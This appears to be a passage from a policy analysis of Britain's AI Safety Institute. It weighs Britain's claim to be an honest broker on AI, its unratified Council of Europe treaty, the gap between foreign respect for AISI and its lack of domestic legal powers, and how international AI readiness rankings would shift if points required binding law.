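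The US government has both sought and limited joint work. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 and the reported request to withhold American models came within a few months of each other. The two are consistent if Washington trusts AISI's competence but wants to control when AISI sees American technology. A British minister who cited the joint work as proof of a secure partnership would be overstating the evidence.

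Foreign governments can also judge Britain by its treaty record. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drawn up the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so is not yet bound by it. The human rights committee urged ministers to publish a timetable for ratification, subject to public consultation. Ratification would not give Britain the right to test frontier models, but it would somewhat limit the government's freedom of action. Other countries may wonder why they should sign a new Manchester Compact when Britain has yet to ratify an existing treaty.

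### Britain as an honest broker

In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be one of the "honest brokers" between countries on AI. An honest broker is a mediator whom the parties trust because it has little to gain from favouring one of them. Business Standard reports that he put AISI forward for a leading role in AI safety and called for a "single set of global principles and standards".

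The case for the claim is that Britain has unusual expertise and no national champion to protect. If an American institute finds a Chinese model dangerous, Chinese officials may suspect a commercial motive, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is uniquely suited to the role in highly technical fields because of its talent and because neither AI superpower created it. AISI's willingness to publish bad news about OpenAI's models supports their argument.

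Britain has a partial national champion in Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and the British government would care about a rule that drove the company's researchers abroad. Britain could lose jobs and investment under strict rules, but it does not control the American parent company that makes the final decisions.

Chinese officials have further reasons for doubt. Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, AISI's leaders have included an official from GCHQ, and the institute examined Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans. AISI may have treated the model fairly, but Chinese officials could hardly regard the examiners as neutral. A Chinese developer's decision to give AISI an unreleased model would be stronger evidence for Britain's claim than any speech at the UN.

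Critics say that Britain's lack of a leading AI developer makes it dependent on others. A mediator must be able to displease either side and keep working, but AISI cannot test unreleased American models if Washington and the companies refuse. The White House's request to withhold models was reported in the same week that Burnham visited New York. British officials played down the request's likely impact and repeated that the country was a world leader in AI security. They may have been right about AISI's abilities, but those abilities alone could not restore its access to models, which was what the request concerned.

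This dependence matters more for some tasks than for others. AISI can develop test methods, compare results from different institutes and examine published models without anyone's permission, and it can do so as a neutral party even during a dispute with Washington. It would have much more trouble judging whether an American company had broken an international agreement, because the company would hold the evidence and the American government might not want Britain to have it.

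A domestic law could make Britain's offer of mediation more convincing, though it would not make Britain neutral. Burnham is asking other governments to accept common standards that his own government does not require any frontier developer to meet, so a foreign minister could fairly ask which British rules the world should copy. Breese describes a government that presents itself as a global leader on AI regulation while it struggles to agree how far the rules should go.

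### Country rankings

Ministers often prefer rankings to critics' opinions because rankings look impartial. How much a ranking reveals about a safety strategy depends on what its compilers count, and most compilers set out to measure something broader.

Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes one of the best-known AI rankings of governments. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2024* measured how ready 188 governments were to use AI in public services. It grouped 40 indicators into ten dimensions, and these into three equally weighted pillars for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Britain came fifth, with 78.88 points out of 100.

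One of the four dimensions in the government pillar, called Vision, rested on whether the country had a national AI strategy. A published strategy earned the full 100. Since the dimension made up a quarter of a pillar, and each pillar a third of the total, the document was worth

100 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 8.33 points.

No indicator measured whether officials could demand access to a frontier model or stop its release, so Britain's score under this heading would have been the same if it had passed a strong law or cut AISI's access to models.

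The United States, Singapore, Britain and Canada would lose those 8.33 points if the index awarded them only to countries where a binding national or EU law now places duties on developers of the most advanced models. France, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea would keep theirs. The table assumes that all eight originally received full marks for their strategies.

| Country | Published score, 2024 | Score if the points required a binding law | Order among these eight |
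|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 79.98 | 79.98 | 1st (was 3rd) |
| France | 79.36 | 79.36 | 2nd (was 4th) |
| United States | 87.03 | 78.70 | 3rd (was 1st) |
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 77.23 | 4th (was 7th) |
| Germany | 76.90 | 76.90 | 5th (was 8th) |
| Singapore | 84.25 | 75.92 | 6th (was 2nd) |
| Britain | 78.88 | 70.55 | 7th (was 5th) |
| Canada | 78.18 | 69.85 | 8th (was 6th) |

Britain would fall further in the full ranking, because EU countries just below these eight, such as Finland, would also overtake it. The new order is no more accurate than the old one, since it gives South Korea full credit for a law with a maximum fine of about $20,000, and the other nine dimensions still measure things such as infrastructure and skills. The calculation shows only that Britain's fifth place is weak evidence of its legal powers. Oxford Insights has since reorganised the index, so the figures apply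 only to the 2024 edition.

The *AI and Democratic Values Index*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, is closer to the human rights committee's concerns. It scores each country on 12 questions, giving one point for yes, half for partly and nothing for no. One question is whether the country has endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and another is whether it has an independent body to oversee AI. Endorsing the principles therefore earns as much as having a working oversight body, although it is much easier. If the oversight question counted for three points, a country that had signed everything but created no such body could score at most 11 out of 14, or 79%, compared with 92% now.

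A third ranking, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) from the Global Center on AI Governance, covered 138 countries and separately assessed government frameworks, government actions and work by groups outside government. This makes it easier to spot a country that has published a great deal and done little. But an action can be a training course or a research grant as well as an enforcement decision, so the law is a better guide to whether officials can stop a dangerous model.

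### Respect abroad and complaints at home

The sharpest conflict is between foreign experts who admire AISI and British critics who say the country has no enforceable protection. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report both praises AISI and lists the missing legal powers.

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into hospital networks and tells the developer, which judges the risk acceptable and releases the model anyway. AISI then publishes its test method. Institutes in other countries repeat the test with Inspect, get the same result and warn their own hospitals. From their point of view, the British strategy has worked very well, because they received accurate information that they could check themselves and never expected AISI to control the developer.

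A British patient has a different experience if a criminal then uses the model to steal their records. AISI had found the danger in time, but nobody had the power to delay the release, and AISI's reputation as the best institute of its kind would not give the patient a remedy. The patient may have a claim against the hospital for poor security, even though the developer had a better chance of preventing the attack.

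Both observers are right, because they are judging different things. The foreign institutes are judging AISI's capacity and whether its work can be checked, and it does well on both. The patient is judging constraint, on which the strategy does badly. A minister does not address the patient's complaint by citing AISI's reputation. Critics make the opposite error if they treat the lack of legal powers as proof that AISI's research is worthless.

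Domestic and foreign opinions of AISI may soon converge. Foreign institutes value AISI partly because it has tested models that they could not get. If developers or the US government stopped supplying those models, AISI would still have its software and staff, but fewer findings that other countries needed. The lack of guaranteed access, which the two parliamentary committees have criticised, would then damage its reputation abroad as well.
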